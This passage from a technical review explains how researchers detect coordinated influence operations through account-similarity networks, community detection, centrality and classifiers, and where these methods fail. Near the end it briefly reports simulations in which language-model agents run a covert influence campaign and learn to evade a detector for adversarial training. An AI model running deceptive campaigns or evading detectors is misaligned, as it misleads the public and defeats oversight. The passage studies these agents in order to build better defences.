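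To decide which accounts were suspicious, the researchers used density, the number of edges in a group divided by the number of possible pairs. Four accounts with five edges have a density of 5/6, or 0.83. The researchers applied two cut-offs together, one on edge weight and one on eigenvector centrality. They tried many combinations and recorded the density of the least dense connected component left in the network each time. They then looked for a point where this minimum jumped, reasoning that only tightly connected groups remained.

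| Platform | Edge-weight percentile | Centrality percentile | Lowest density before the jump | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 50th | 45th | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.90 |
| X | 85th | 99th | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Telegram | 99th | 99th | 0.18 | 0.87 |

The procedure needs no labels, and using the minimum is cautious because one loose group can rule out a setting. But the researchers chose the jumps by judgement, and the criterion relies on everyone in a team sharing mostly the same links. If one central account shares links with nine others that have none in common with each other, the density is only 9/45, or 0.20. The method would therefore tend to filter out an operation that gives each account its own set of links.

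### What the election networks contained

Applied to each platform separately, the link method flagged 33 Telegram channels and 19 X accounts. The Telegram channels often shared links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and its video service Ruptly. In the combined network, the coordinated accounts made up about 1% of the Telegram channels but posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated outlets, and none had a declared connection to a media organisation. This is the study's strongest sign of a possible foreign operation, but the accounts could also belong to people who like Russian media. The researchers present the pattern as potential interference.

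Other groups looked less sinister. The 19 accounts on X shared Fox News 880 times and no other outlet more than 13 times, and many had similar conservative profiles. On Facebook, the text comparison found 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning news network. Accounts run by one media company will publish similar things, and Cinus and colleagues found almost nothing misleading in these posts.

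Most edges between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels, while the Facebook accounts stayed largely separate. The combined results included 233 coordinated accounts on Telegram, 764 on X and 25 on Facebook. The single-platform searches had found at most 90 on Telegram (33 by links and 57 by text) and 240 on X (19 by links and 221 by text). Most of the flagged accounts on Telegram and X therefore seem to have come from the comparison between platforms.

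Comparing accounts across platforms is the part of the method with the least evidence behind it. When Cinus and colleagues tested their method on the 26 labelled campaigns, precision was above 0.9 and recall about 0.1, but all those campaigns took place on Twitter. The researchers acknowledge that similarity scores are distributed differently on each platform, so a combined network may favour some platforms over others. The nodes also represent different things, since a Telegram channel broadcasts to subscribers and a Facebook page may have several administrators. If a news site posts its own articles through its X account and its Telegram channel, the network will have a strong edge between the two even though no deception is involved.

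The link and text methods flagged almost entirely different accounts, with an overlap of 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and none on Facebook. Either method alone would therefore have missed most of the accounts the other found. The small overlap is consistent with operators dividing the work, but it could also mean that the two methods picked up unrelated groups, some of them innocent. The study has no labels to show which explanation is right.

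### The price of more layers

Each extra trace takes more computation. Before filtering, the repost layer of the British data in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* had 380 million edges, and all five layers together had about 2.1 billion, more than half of them from mentions. Each layer also needs its own minimum number of shared actions and its own weight cut-off, so that network's five layers required ten settings, in addition to the choice of clustering algorithm.

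Adding layers also brings in more ordinary behaviour, especially when a platform encourages people to copy each other. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) warns that the similarities a platform promotes produce the larger networks, and that many of the matches are probably organic. In the TikTok data of Wohlert and colleagues, the music layer contained 87% of the edges across all seven layers. Merging those layers without weights would have produced a network that mostly showed which accounts used the same songs.

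Combining traces makes most sense when the analyst does not know which tactic an operation uses, which Iannucci and colleagues point out is normal early in an investigation. If the tactic is already known, as with the accounts that quoted Doppelgänger's posts, a single well-chosen trace takes less work and produces fewer false leads.

Merged edges are also harder to interpret, because the innocent explanation for a match depends on the kind of behaviour that matched. An analyst who merges the layers should record which ones produced each edge. The analyst can then rank a pair of accounts linked only by a popular song below a pair linked by the same captions and the same obscure website.

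## Finding groups and degrees of coordination in the network

Even a filtered network can contain hundreds of thousands of edges, and the analyst still has to work out which accounts belong together. One way is to filter so strictly that the network breaks apart, then treat each connected piece as a group. The other is to keep edges of many weights and divide the network with a community-detection algorithm. Mannocci and colleagues cite 18 works that use connected pieces, 16 that use the Louvain algorithm and five that use its successor, Leiden.

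### Connected pieces

Suppose that six accounts remain after filtering. Edges of weight 0.9 join A, B and C to one another, edges of weight 0.4 join D, E and F, and one edge of weight 0.3 joins C to D. The connected components depend on the minimum weight the analyst sets:

| Minimum weight | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C, D, E and F |
| 0.35 | A, B and C; D, E and F |
| 0.5 | A, B and C |

This method is easy to explain and check, and a strict cut-off leaves only strong edges. But a single edge is enough to merge two groups, as in the first row, and a strict cut-off removes looser groups such as D, E and F.

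### Modularity and resolution

Louvain looks for the division of the network with the highest modularity, a score that compares the weight inside groups with the weight that chance would put there:

modularity = sum over all groups of [w/W − γ × (s/S)²]

Here w is the total weight of the edges inside the group, W is the total weight of all edges in the network, and s is the sum of the members' total edge weights. S is the same sum for all accounts, which equals 2W because every edge has two ends. The analyst sets the resolution γ, which is normally 1.

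In the example, W is 4.2 and S is 8.4. The group of A, B and C scores 2.7/4.2 − (5.7/8.4)² = 0.18. The group of D, E and F also scores 0.18, so the modularity is 0.36. Putting all six accounts in one group gives zero. Louvain would therefore find the two groups without any minimum weight.

Merging two groups raises modularity only if the weight between them exceeds γ × s₁ × s₂/S. In the example, this threshold is 5.7 × 2.7/8.4 = 1.8, and the weight between the two groups is only 0.3, so merging them would lower modularity.

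Louvain starts with every account in its own group and moves accounts one at a time to whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Some of the resulting groups can be poorly connected internally. Leiden corrects this, which is partly why Tardelli and colleagues used it in their study of changing communities.

A higher resolution produces more, smaller groups, but it does not select the most strongly linked ones. At a resolution of 2.5, A, B and C would split into single accounts, while D, E and F would stay together. A and B both have heavy edges, so the weight expected between them by chance is 1.8 × 1.8/8.4 = 0.39. Multiplied by the resolution of 2.5, this is 0.96, more than the actual weight of 0.9 between them.

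A low resolution can hide small teams in a large network. For example, a network with 276,775 edges of equal weight, as many as the filtered British network has, might contain two groups of 20 accounts. Within each group, every account is linked to every other, and the groups' only other edge is one that joins them. At a resolution of 1.5, merging the groups raises modularity if the total weight between them is more than 0.39 times the weight of one edge, so the single edge is enough.

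No community-detection setting is right for every network. Tardelli and colleagues' results on the Honduran operation were sensitive to the resolution, which they tuned using the labels. Iannucci and colleagues also used labels for one of the Louvain methods in their benchmark, reporting only the community with the highest F1.

### Yes or no, or a matter of degree

Pacheco and colleagues treated the accounts left after filtering as coordinated and all others as uncoordinated. Nizzoli and colleagues reject such cut-offs. They argue that coordination, like automation, comes in degrees and that every online community has some. They want to measure how much each group has instead of choosing one level for the whole network.

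Binary labels are useful in practice because a platform eventually has to decide whether to suspend an account, even if it starts with a graded score. Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can feed directly into automated decisions, although they consider them the least informative kind of output.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "coordination" to mean both similarity and joint action. Nizzoli and colleagues define it as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity" between users, which can vary by degree. Meta's current definition of inauthentic behaviour refers to who controls the accounts. Whether one person runs two accounts usually has a yes-or-no answer, even though the evidence can be weak or strong. The claim that every community is coordinated to some extent is therefore plausible if coordination means similarity, but doubtful if it means joint action,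 because independent accounts also overlap by chance.

### Raising the minimum weight step by step

To measure degrees of coordination, Nizzoli and colleagues combined the two ways of finding groups in an algorithm with a moving threshold:

1. Run Louvain on the filtered network and record the communities. Set the threshold to the lowest edge weight.
2. Raise the threshold by a small fixed amount.
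3. Delete every edge below the threshold and every account left without an edge.
4. Run Louvain on the remaining network, starting from the communities found in the previous round. This makes it possible to follow a community from one round to the next, though communities can still split or merge.
5. Record the new communities and return to step 2, until the threshold reaches the heaviest edges.

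The coordination level is the threshold's percentile rank, the proportion of edges in the filtered network whose weight is no higher than the threshold. At a coordination level of 0.9, only about the heaviest tenth of the edges remain. In the example with six accounts, D, E and F disappear once the threshold passes a weight of 0.4. Four of the seven edges weigh 0.4 or less, so this group lasts until a coordination level of 4/7, or about 0.57. A, B and C last until 1.

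The percentile depends on the rest of the network, so the same coordination level can mean different things in two datasets. If the network also had 93 edges of weight 0.95 between other accounts, A, B and C would disappear at 7/100, or 0.07, even though their behaviour had not changed.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* uses the procedure to score each account by the threshold at which it drops out. As the paper describes it, an account drops out when it is no longer connected to the largest component, so a very tight group with only weak links to everyone else would drop out early and score low. Nizzoli and colleagues avoid this problem by removing only accounts that have no edges left.

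### From the British network to seven communities

Nizzoli and colleagues applied the algorithm to the British superspreaders' repost network, which had 276,775 edges after disparity filtering. With a resolution of 1.5 and a minimum size of 20, Louvain found seven communities, which the researchers identified from their members' hashtags. The sizes in the table come from the propaganda paper, which repeated the analysis on the same data.

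| Community | Accounts | Pattern as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|
| Labour supporters | 5,213 | Shrank steadily |
| Conservative supporters | 2,279 | Small, strongly linked core and many weakly linked members |
| Tactical voters against the Conservatives | 2,258 | Shrank steadily |
| Scottish National Party supporters | 491 | A few strongly linked accounts, scattered |
| Backto60 pension campaigners | 296 | Shrank steadily |
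| Conservatives attacking Labour, mainly over antisemitism | 107 | Stayed together to about 0.55 |
| Loan-charge campaigners | 101 | Stayed together to about 0.9 |

The loan charge was a tax on people who had received disguised pay to avoid income tax. Campaigners objected that it was retrospective and had contributed to several suicides. Nearly all of these 101 accounts were still in the network when only about the heaviest tenth of its edges remained.

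The study concludes that small groups of activists and political antagonists were more coordinated than the main parties' supporters. This is true of the loan-charge and anti-Labour groups, but Backto60 shrank much as the Labour community did. The propaganda paper found that Backto60 had the lowest average coordination of the seven communities, although the network diagram showed it as a compact cluster of strongly linked accounts.

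The groups fit British politics well. The Conservatives were clearly separate from everyone else, while Labour supporters and tactical voters had many links to each other. Shared politics alone could produce this pattern.

### What the shape of a group adds

The researchers also measured how each community's internal structure changed as the threshold rose.

Density, the share of possible edges that exist, shows whether the most strongly linked accounts are linked to one another. In Backto60, density jumped at a coordination level of about 0.8, so the group had a close-knit core even though most members had dropped out by that level. Density fell among the Scottish nationalists, which suggests that their most strongly linked accounts were not working as one team.

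Density is hard to compare between groups of different sizes. If every account has ten edges, density is 0.34 in a group of 30 accounts and 0.003 in a group of 3,000. *Setting the clock* instead measures cohesion, the average weight of the edges inside a community. Cohesion ignores missing edges, so a group in which one account is strongly linked to nine others can score as high as one in which all ten are strongly linked to each other.

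The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of the same account are linked to each other. It is 0 if nine accounts are linked only to a central one, and 1 if all ten are linked to each other. Two separate groups of five, each fully linked, would also score 1, although their combined density is only 0.44. In the British data, clustering rose with the threshold for Labour, the Conservatives and especially Backto60. Some clustering is automatic in a similarity network, because all accounts that reposted the same post start out linked to each other.

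Assortativity measures whether accounts with many edges tend to link to each other. It ranges from −1 to 1, and the star with nine outer accounts has a value of −1. The Labour and anti-Labour communities had moderately negative values, which Nizzoli and colleagues interpreted as a few hubs supported by many less important accounts. Backto60 had a value of around 0.8, which they interpreted as a clique of equals.

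It's unclear whether either pattern shows planning. Nizzoli and colleagues associate hubs surrounded by minor accounts with online manipulation. Mannocci and colleagues suggest that a negative value may indicate spontaneous behaviour, and that links among highly connected accounts may indicate central organisation. A hub may also just be a very active account, as Weber and Falzon suspected in their Australian data.

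### Bot scores

Nizzoli and colleagues compared coordination with Botometer scores and found almost no correlation. Only the loan-charge group had noticeably higher bot scores. Twitter had suspended more accounts in the two Conservative communities than elsewhere, and among Backto60 accounts, suspensions became less common as coordination rose. Nizzoli and colleagues concluded that coordination and automation are separate.

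Bots and coordination are separate concepts, but they can occur together. *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of hate speech and inauthentic accounts, notes that the two often overlap strongly and cites the British study as an exception. The developers of the moving threshold later found such an overlap in American data.

### What a high edge weight measures

In the British network, a heavy edge means that two very active accounts reposted many of the same less popular posts, relative to everything they reposted during the month. The weight does not show when the accounts reposted, whether they were in contact or who ran them. An edge that remains at a coordination level of 0.9 is heavier than most others in that network, but its weight still measures only similarity in reposting.

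The narrow interests of the loan-charge campaigners could account for much of their similarity. Labour supporters could choose among a huge number of posts about health, climate, Brexit and Jeremy Corbyn, but the campaigners had far fewer posts about one disputed tax to choose from. Nizzoli and colleagues' analysis of the wording supports this explanation. The most coordinated loan-charge and Backto60 accounts wrote much more about their specific causes than the rest of their communities, which used general Labour themes. The study has no null model for accounts that care about a single issue, so it can't distinguish organised reposting from a shared interest.

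A high level of coordination does not show that a group is harmful either. The propaganda paper used a text classifier to estimate how propagandistic each account's tweets were, then averaged the scores of the accounts above each coordination level. Propaganda rose with coordination among the tactical voters (a correlation of 0.81) and the anti-Labour group (0.74), but fell in Backto60 (−0.90). These correlations are less precise than they look, because each average includes all the accounts from higher levels, so the points are not independent. The paper treats the tactical voters as potentially harmful, but the tweets it quotes include ordinary appeals to vote and messages from a template inviting people to say why they were voting Labour.

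### Later versions and criticism

Tardelli and colleagues' re-analysis of the British data in seven-day windows raises doubts about the study's clearest case, the loan-charge group. The group split up and had no community of its own among the ten largest. Its closest match was one of the three Labour communities. The new analysis used a different algorithm and reported only the largest groups, so the campaigners may still have formed a small community. But a group that stays together as the minimum weight rises may not stay together under another method.

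In *Multifaceted online coordinated behavior in the 2020 US presidential election*, some of the same researchers (Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues, 2024) describe the original reading of the moving-threshold curves as manual and subjective, because an analyst had to look at how a community's size fell and decide where the curve turned. They replaced this judgement with the area under a curve that plots the share of members remaining against the coordination level.

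The area under the curve equals the average level at which members drop out, so it is easy to reproduce, but very different groups can get the same score. A community that loses members at a constant rate scores 0.5, as does one that stays complete until 0.5 and then collapses, or one in which half the members leave at the start and the other half stay to the end. The last of these could be a tight team surrounded by casual supporters, the kind of structure the full curve was meant to reveal.

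The American results also show how much the earlier filtering matters. Nearly all the selected accounts in the British study ended up in a community, but the backbone in the American study kept only 9,911 of 87,410 superspreaders, about 11%. The American scores therefore apply only to a small and unusually well-connected part of an already unusual group.

The ten largest communities ranged in size from 4,522 mainstream Republicans to 31 accounts supporting the Hong Kong protests. As in Britain, the main parties' communities shrank as the threshold rose. But 1,553 Republicans who promoted conspiracy theories stayed together at high thresholds, as did 69 supporters of independence for Biafra, in Nigeria, who hoped Donald Trump would help their cause. Large groups could therefore be tightly coordinated too.

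Many members of both groups also had high bot scores. Twitter had suspended a large share of the conspiracy group but very few of the Biafra supporters. The researchers suggest that the Biafra group may have been genuine or careful to stay within the rules, or that Twitter's moderation missed it.

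## How well similarity networks recover known operations

The British and American election data had no labels, so the researchers could show how tightly a group was linked but not whether it was an influence operation. Labelled campaigns allow a direct test. Luceri and colleagues ran the main early test, released in 2023 and published in 2024.

The study used 49 million tweets by labelled accounts and about 13 million by controls. The campaigns came from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Egypt and the UAE. The researchers treated Egypt and the UAE as one country because their operations had mostly the same targets. They merged all the campaigns from each country, since a real analyst would find them mixed together. They compared accounts on five traces: reposts, links, hashtag sequences, similar text, and fast reposts (made within seconds of the original).

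### Removing weak edges

Luceri and colleagues began with the usual method, which deletes low-weight edges and flags every account that still has an edge. They tried the settings from earlier studies, then searched for the settings that gave the highest AUC.

| Trace | Earlier setting | AUC | Tuned setting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Heaviest 0.5% of edges | 0.61 | Heaviest 20% | 0.72 |
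| Reposts | Heaviest 0.5% of edges | 0.55 | Heaviest 20% | 0.69 |
| Hashtag sequences | 5 or more hashtags | 0.59 | 3 or more, heaviest 35% | 0.68 |
| Fast reposts | Within 10 seconds | 0.53 | Within 60 seconds, heaviest 50% | 0.62 |
| Text | Similarity of 0.7 or more | 0.47 | 0.95 or more | 0.52 |

The earlier settings have AUCs near 0.5, about what guessing would give, but a method can score that low even when most of the accounts it flags are inauthentic. When a method only divides accounts into flagged and unflagged, its AUC is the average of its recall and the share of controls it leaves unflagged. A cut-off that flags 10% of an operation's accounts and no controls has perfect precision but an AUC of only (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55. Pacheco and colleagues chose strict settings, accepting lower recall to get higher precision. The tuned settings score higher mostly because they are looser, and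 an analyst without labels could not have found them.

The disparity filter did not help either. On the text network, its precision and recall were both zero, probably because text weights all lay between 0.7 and 1, and this filter deletes edges when an account's weights are nearly equal.

### Removing peripheral accounts

Luceri and colleagues then ranked accounts by eigenvector centrality and removed those with low scores. An account's centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities. The calculation starts every account with a score of 1, then repeatedly replaces each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores and rescales so that the highest is 1, until the scores settle.

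Suppose that accounts A, B, C and D are all linked to one another, E is linked only to D, and F and G are linked only to each other. The unweighted centrality scores are 1 for D, 0.92 for A, B and C, 0.32 for E, and zero for F and G. If the edge between F and G has a weight of 0.95 and all the others have a weight of 0.3, an edge-weight cut-off of 0.9 would flag only F and G, which unweighted centrality ranks last.

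A heavy edge means that an account closely resembles at least one other, while high centrality means that it resembles many well-connected accounts, perhaps weakly. A large operation should produce high centrality. With both methods tuned, switching from edge weight to centrality raised precision by 0.42 on average, with little change in recall. The switch also raised F1, the combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.17 and AUC by 0.11.

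The researchers also fused the five networks into one by any-layer union. The table gives the AUC of the centrality method for each country.

| Country | Reposts | Links | Hashtag sequences | Text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Russia | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Venezuela | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| China | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
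| Iran | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Egypt and UAE | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The fused network averaged an AUC of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.77 (the paper's results section gives 0.83 and 0.76). Links alone did almost as well, with an average AUC of 0.82, and for Egypt and the UAE the fused network was worse than every trace in the table. Its main advantage is that it contained between 84% and 97% of each country's labelled accounts, whereas the hashtag network contained only 17% of the Chinese ones.

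Luceri and colleagues recommend that analysts without labels flag accounts with a centrality above 0.01, which gave a precision above 99% and an average AUC above 0.70. This threshold may not work for networks of other sizes. Software often scales centralities so that their squares sum to 1, in which case 20,000 equally central accounts would each have a centrality of only 0.007.

The method also assumes that the best-connected accounts belong to the operation. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025), a study without labelled accounts, warns that this may not be true. The assumption failed in the Iran 6 data, where eigenvector centrality did far worse than ranking accounts at random.

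### Learning from labelled accounts

If some labels are available, a program can learn what an operation's position in the network looks like. Luceri and colleagues used node2vec to take 16 random walks of 16 steps along the edges from each account. It then gave each account a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for accounts whose walks passed through similar surroundings. They trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on these lists to separate labelled accounts from controls.

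On the fused networks, the classifier averaged an AUC of 0.95, an F1 of 0.83 and a precision of 0.96. Those figures imply a recall of a little over 0.7, so it missed more than a quarter of the labelled accounts. On a single network of all six countries, precision was 0.95, recall 0.70 and AUC 0.92. When the classifier was trained on accounts active before a given year and tested on accounts that joined an operation later, precision stayed close to perfect, and F1 passed 0.70 by 2017.

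The main test used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the classifier on nine tenths of the accounts and tests it on the remaining tenth. Each test account was in the same network as the known members of its own operation. The test therefore measures how well the method finds the last tenth of an operation when the analyst already knows the rest. This is useful after a platform has suspended most of a network, but finding a new operation is harder.

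Re-runs on the collection by Seckin and colleagues gave lower figures for the same procedure. In *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2025) got AUCs of 0.81 on a Chinese dataset and 0.76 on an Iranian one. They also sorted all posts into clusters with similar meanings and applied the usual TF-IDF with each cluster as an item, instead of averaging the similarity of pairs of tweets. This raised the text trace's AUC from 0.33 to 0.91 on the Chinese dataset and from 0.52 to 0.94 on the Iranian one. The result supports the suspicion that averaging caused much of the text trace's poor performance, although clusters of meaning can also separate accounts that merely discuss different subjects.

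### Busy operations and quiet controls

All these scores depend on a comparison with control accounts, and that comparison was uneven because the data contained the full histories of the labelled accounts but at most 100 posts from each control. The Chinese data used by Luceri and colleagues averaged about 2,660 tweets per labelled account and 46 per control. Counts published by Seckin and colleagues show that the gap varies between campaigns.

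| Campaign | Posts per labelled account | Posts per control |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 9,547 | 45 |
| Iran 3 | 9,348 | 41 |
| China 1 | 2,715 | 42 |
| UAE | 362 | 36 |
| Iran 4 | 101 | 40 |
| Thailand | 47 | 48 |
| Iran 5 | 24 | 34 |

A gap in post counts like the Chinese one can create a cluster without any coordination. Suppose each post uses one item and all accounts draw from the same pool. The number of items two accounts share by chance then grows with the product of their post counts, so two labelled accounts would share about 3,400 times as many as two controls. If one in a thousand control pairs shared an item, about 97% of labelled pairs would. The best fused network ignored edge weights, so a single shared item could be enough for an edge.

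The activity filter that Silva and colleagues apply before their null model shows roughly how well activity alone separates campaign accounts from controls. It does not compare accounts with each other, yet it kept 85% of the labelled Cuban accounts and only 5% of the controls. Used as a detector, it would have an AUC of (0.85 + 0.95)/2 = 0.90. Across the nine campaigns, the same calculation averages 0.76, with a low of 0.53 for Iran 4. Luceri and colleagues' best edge-filtering result was 0.72. The datasets differ, and Silva and colleagues left out campaigns with few active accounts, but a rule that ignores coordination should not do this well.

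Similarity probably adds something. Among accounts that had already passed the filter, the null model still averaged an AUC of about 0.75, though busier accounts also have more partners to count. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that controls may form separate networks simply because their activity or keywords differ, but they did not report how well a classifier using only post counts would perform. Seckin and colleagues suggest choosing labelled and control accounts with matching periods of activity.

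Later network studies mostly kept the same controls. Gerard and colleagues tested their method on small samples and found that 5% to 10% of each user's posts was nearly enough. But taking 5% of every account's posts in the Cuban data would leave about 477 per labelled account and two per control, the same ratio as in the full data.

Some studies of single accounts have dealt with the problem directly. *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (2022) tested a detector on tweets about the 2020 American election, using only the labelled accounts' activity during that election instead of their whole histories. The detector reached an AUC of 0.82. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had tied to the Internet Research Agency. They cut the ordinary users' histories to the length of the labelled ones and modelled how each user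 chose between starting threads and replying. Their classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for labelled accounts and ordinary users) of 0.95. With only the first three actions, it still reached 0.91, partly because the agency's accounts tended to begin by opening several threads, while most newcomers reply to other people's.

A detector that learns to treat busy accounts as suspicious may fail badly on another platform. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compares the agency's accounts on Twitter and Reddit. In its Twitter data, the agency's accounts averaged about 2,500 actions, compared with 117 for ordinary accounts. On Reddit, the agency's accounts averaged 111 and ordinary accounts about 6,200. Models trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit against controls with similar posting volumes still ranked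 the agency's accounts well, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94. Most of that performance came from the hours of the day at which the accounts posted.

These studies show that operation accounts can behave differently even when volumes match. But none of them links accounts by similarity, so it is still unknown how much of the networks' success would remain under a fair set of controls. The Thai campaign, with almost equal post counts, would be a good place to start.

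### What the labels leave out

The labels limit what any test can show because they cover only the accounts that one platform found and chose to attribute and publish. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter's procedure for identifying these accounts is opaque. If its investigators relied partly on similar behaviour, the labelled accounts will be the ones that similarity methods most easily find, and the better-disguised accounts will be missing from the test.

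Operation accounts that the platform overlooked may also be among the controls. Suppose a method flags 80 labelled accounts and 20 controls, giving a measured precision of 0.80. If 15 of those controls belong to the operation, the true precision is 0.95. Supervised models face a worse problem, because they would learn to treat the behaviour of those 15 accounts as normal. Measured recall can be too high, because undiscovered accounts don't count as missed.

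Labels also apply to whole accounts. Seckin and colleagues point out that the data include each account's entire timeline, even posts that weren't part of the operation, so a hijacked account's timeline may include years of posts by its previous owner. In the median campaign, the controls covered only 44% of the days on which the operation posted and 31% of its hashtags, so a classifier can separate the two groups partly by period or topic.

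### When operation accounts are rare

The share of labelled accounts in a test set is usually far higher than on a real platform. In the six networks used by Minici, Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *IOHunter*, it ranged from 2.3% for Cuba to 38.4% for Russia. Precision depends heavily on this share:

precision = (recall × share) / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))

The false-alarm rate is the proportion of innocent accounts that the method flags. Luceri and colleagues report a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.95 for their combined network. If the data had the same mix as their Chinese accounts, 6.4% of which were labelled as part of an operation, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.25%. The table applies this recall and false-alarm rate to a million accounts.

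| Share in the operation | Operation accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 44,800 | 2,340 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 2,475 | 0.74 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 2,498 | 0.22 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 2,500 | 0.03 |

The method is the same in every row. At one operation account in a thousand, nearly four out of five accusations would be false.

Precision can mislead when most of the test accounts belong to influence operations. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reports that a detector trained on one Russian campaign found 24,247 of 25,667 accounts in other campaigns, about 94%, and wrongly flagged 11 of 629 control accounts. Its precision on those test accounts is 99.95%, but at the same error rates it would be about 5% if one account in a thousand belonged to an operation.

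*TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021) trained a Reddit detector on 200 control accounts and 28 accounts that a journalist had connected to a UAE operation. The detector reached 99.6% precision in cross-validation, then flagged 13 of the 43,183 accounts it was run on. A false-alarm rate of 0.03% would produce 13 flags even if none of those accounts belonged to the operation, and a test with 200 controls cannot measure a rate that low. Even with no false alarms among the 200 controls, the true rate could be 1.5%, which would mean about 650 false flags. The 13 accounts may well have belonged to the operation, but only a separate investigation of each could show that.

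An analyst can reduce false accusations by searching a set of accounts in which the operation's share is high. Accounts that quoted the Doppelgänger seed posts were probably such a set, so even a mediocre detector would have wrongly flagged few of them. Searching everyone who mentioned an election is much riskier.

### Campaigns that the model has not seen

Minici and colleagues built IOHunter partly to find operations that differ from those in the training data. It combines the average meaning of an account's posts with its number of edges in the fused network, then passes this information along the edges so that each account's score also reflects its neighbours. The researchers tested it within each country and then on a country left out of training. In a third test, they added labelled examples from the new country, just 0.1% of its training accounts. They report macro-F1 scores.

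| Country tested | Trained on the same country | Trained on the other five | Other five plus 0.1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Cuba | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| UAE | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Russia | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Iran | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The Chinese result is close to useless. Only 3.3% of those accounts are labelled, so a program that flagged nobody would have an F1 of 0.98 for the controls and zero for the labelled accounts, a macro-F1 of 0.49. Venezuela and Cuba lost less than a tenth, which suggests that some operations resemble each other. However, one of the model's inputs is the number of edges, which depends on how much an account posts, so some of what carries over between countries may be the shared difference between full histories and capped ones.

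Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, found that performance fell more steeply for detectors based on text and on how posts spread. The detectors' mean F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 when the training and test accounts came from the same state actor, and 0.52 to 0.55 when they came from different ones. The operators in these archives were not reacting to the detectors, so a live operation could be even harder to detect.

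### Simulated operations as test data

Unlike platform labels, simulations can provide an exact record of which accounts belonged to an operation and which of them worked together. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulates an influence operation run by language-model agents among other agents that play ordinary users. Agents with minimal information about their teammates coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that discussed strategy together. Coordinated accounts may therefore leave no trace of planning for a detector to find.

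A simulation can also vary how rare the operation is. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) tests a detector on simulated campaigns, changing the campaign's share of activity and the fraction of messages the analyst sees. Such a test can show directly where precision drops sharply, whereas a labelled archive offers only one mixture of campaign and ordinary activity per campaign.

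Ordinary users are hard to simulate realistically. In the Telegram simulation built by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the channels wrote too much alike for detectors to work. The simulation's daily volume of posts about the wars in Gaza and Iran was more realistic, with a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume, against 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the real channels posted about 10.6 times as much on the subject as in the previous week, and the simulated ones only 2.2 times as much. A classifier could tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. Antonakaki and Ioannidis got more informative results by planting simulated campaigns among real channels, which keeps the exact labels without requiring simulated ordinary users.

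Simulated operators have so far proved most useful for training. In the second study by Tian and Rizoiu, agents that imitated real campaigns learned to avoid a detector while the detector learned to catch them. A detector trained against these agents reached an F1 of 0.81 on real state actors it had never seen, compared with 0.62 for one trained only on the archives. Because the test accounts were real, this result does not depend on how lifelike the simulated agents were, though the labels and controls have the same weaknesses as before.

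## What similar behaviour does and does not show about deception

An analyst who finds a cluster of similarly behaving accounts on a live platform has no labels to show whether they are a covert operation. Concluding that they are requires four inferences, each of which has a rival explanation.

| Inference | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The similarity is greater than chance would produce | Busy accounts and popular items overlap anyway |
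| The accounts acted together | Separate people share an interest or react to the same news |
| They misled others about who they were or what they were doing | Fans, volunteers, activists or sister newspapers coordinate openly |
| They did it to sway public discussion | Spammers and advertisers also hide their identity, but to sell things |

Null models mainly filter out chance overlap, and are much less effective against similarity caused by shared interests or breaking news, either of which can link people who don't know each other.

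Other groups do coordinate, and a similarity network links them correctly. Fans of a singer may agree on a hashtag for the day an album comes out, and a party's volunteers may paste a message that headquarters wrote. A newspaper group may send one article to dozens of local pages at a scheduled minute, much as the 28 Canadian television outlets with one owner matched one another. Mannocci and colleagues add that democratic institutions coordinate their messages during emergencies.

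People who press the same share button can post identical text without any agreement between them. For example, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), an article about a suspected network of fake accounts, has a button for sharing on X that fills in a ready-written sentence and a link.

Malkamäki and colleagues argue that researchers usually can't verify intent directly and should infer it from several indicators together. They ask whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are what they seem, whether their interactions are coordinated, and whether anybody has disclosed all this. They consider coordination alone unlikely to amount to strategic deception.

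### Operations compared with Congress and Parliament

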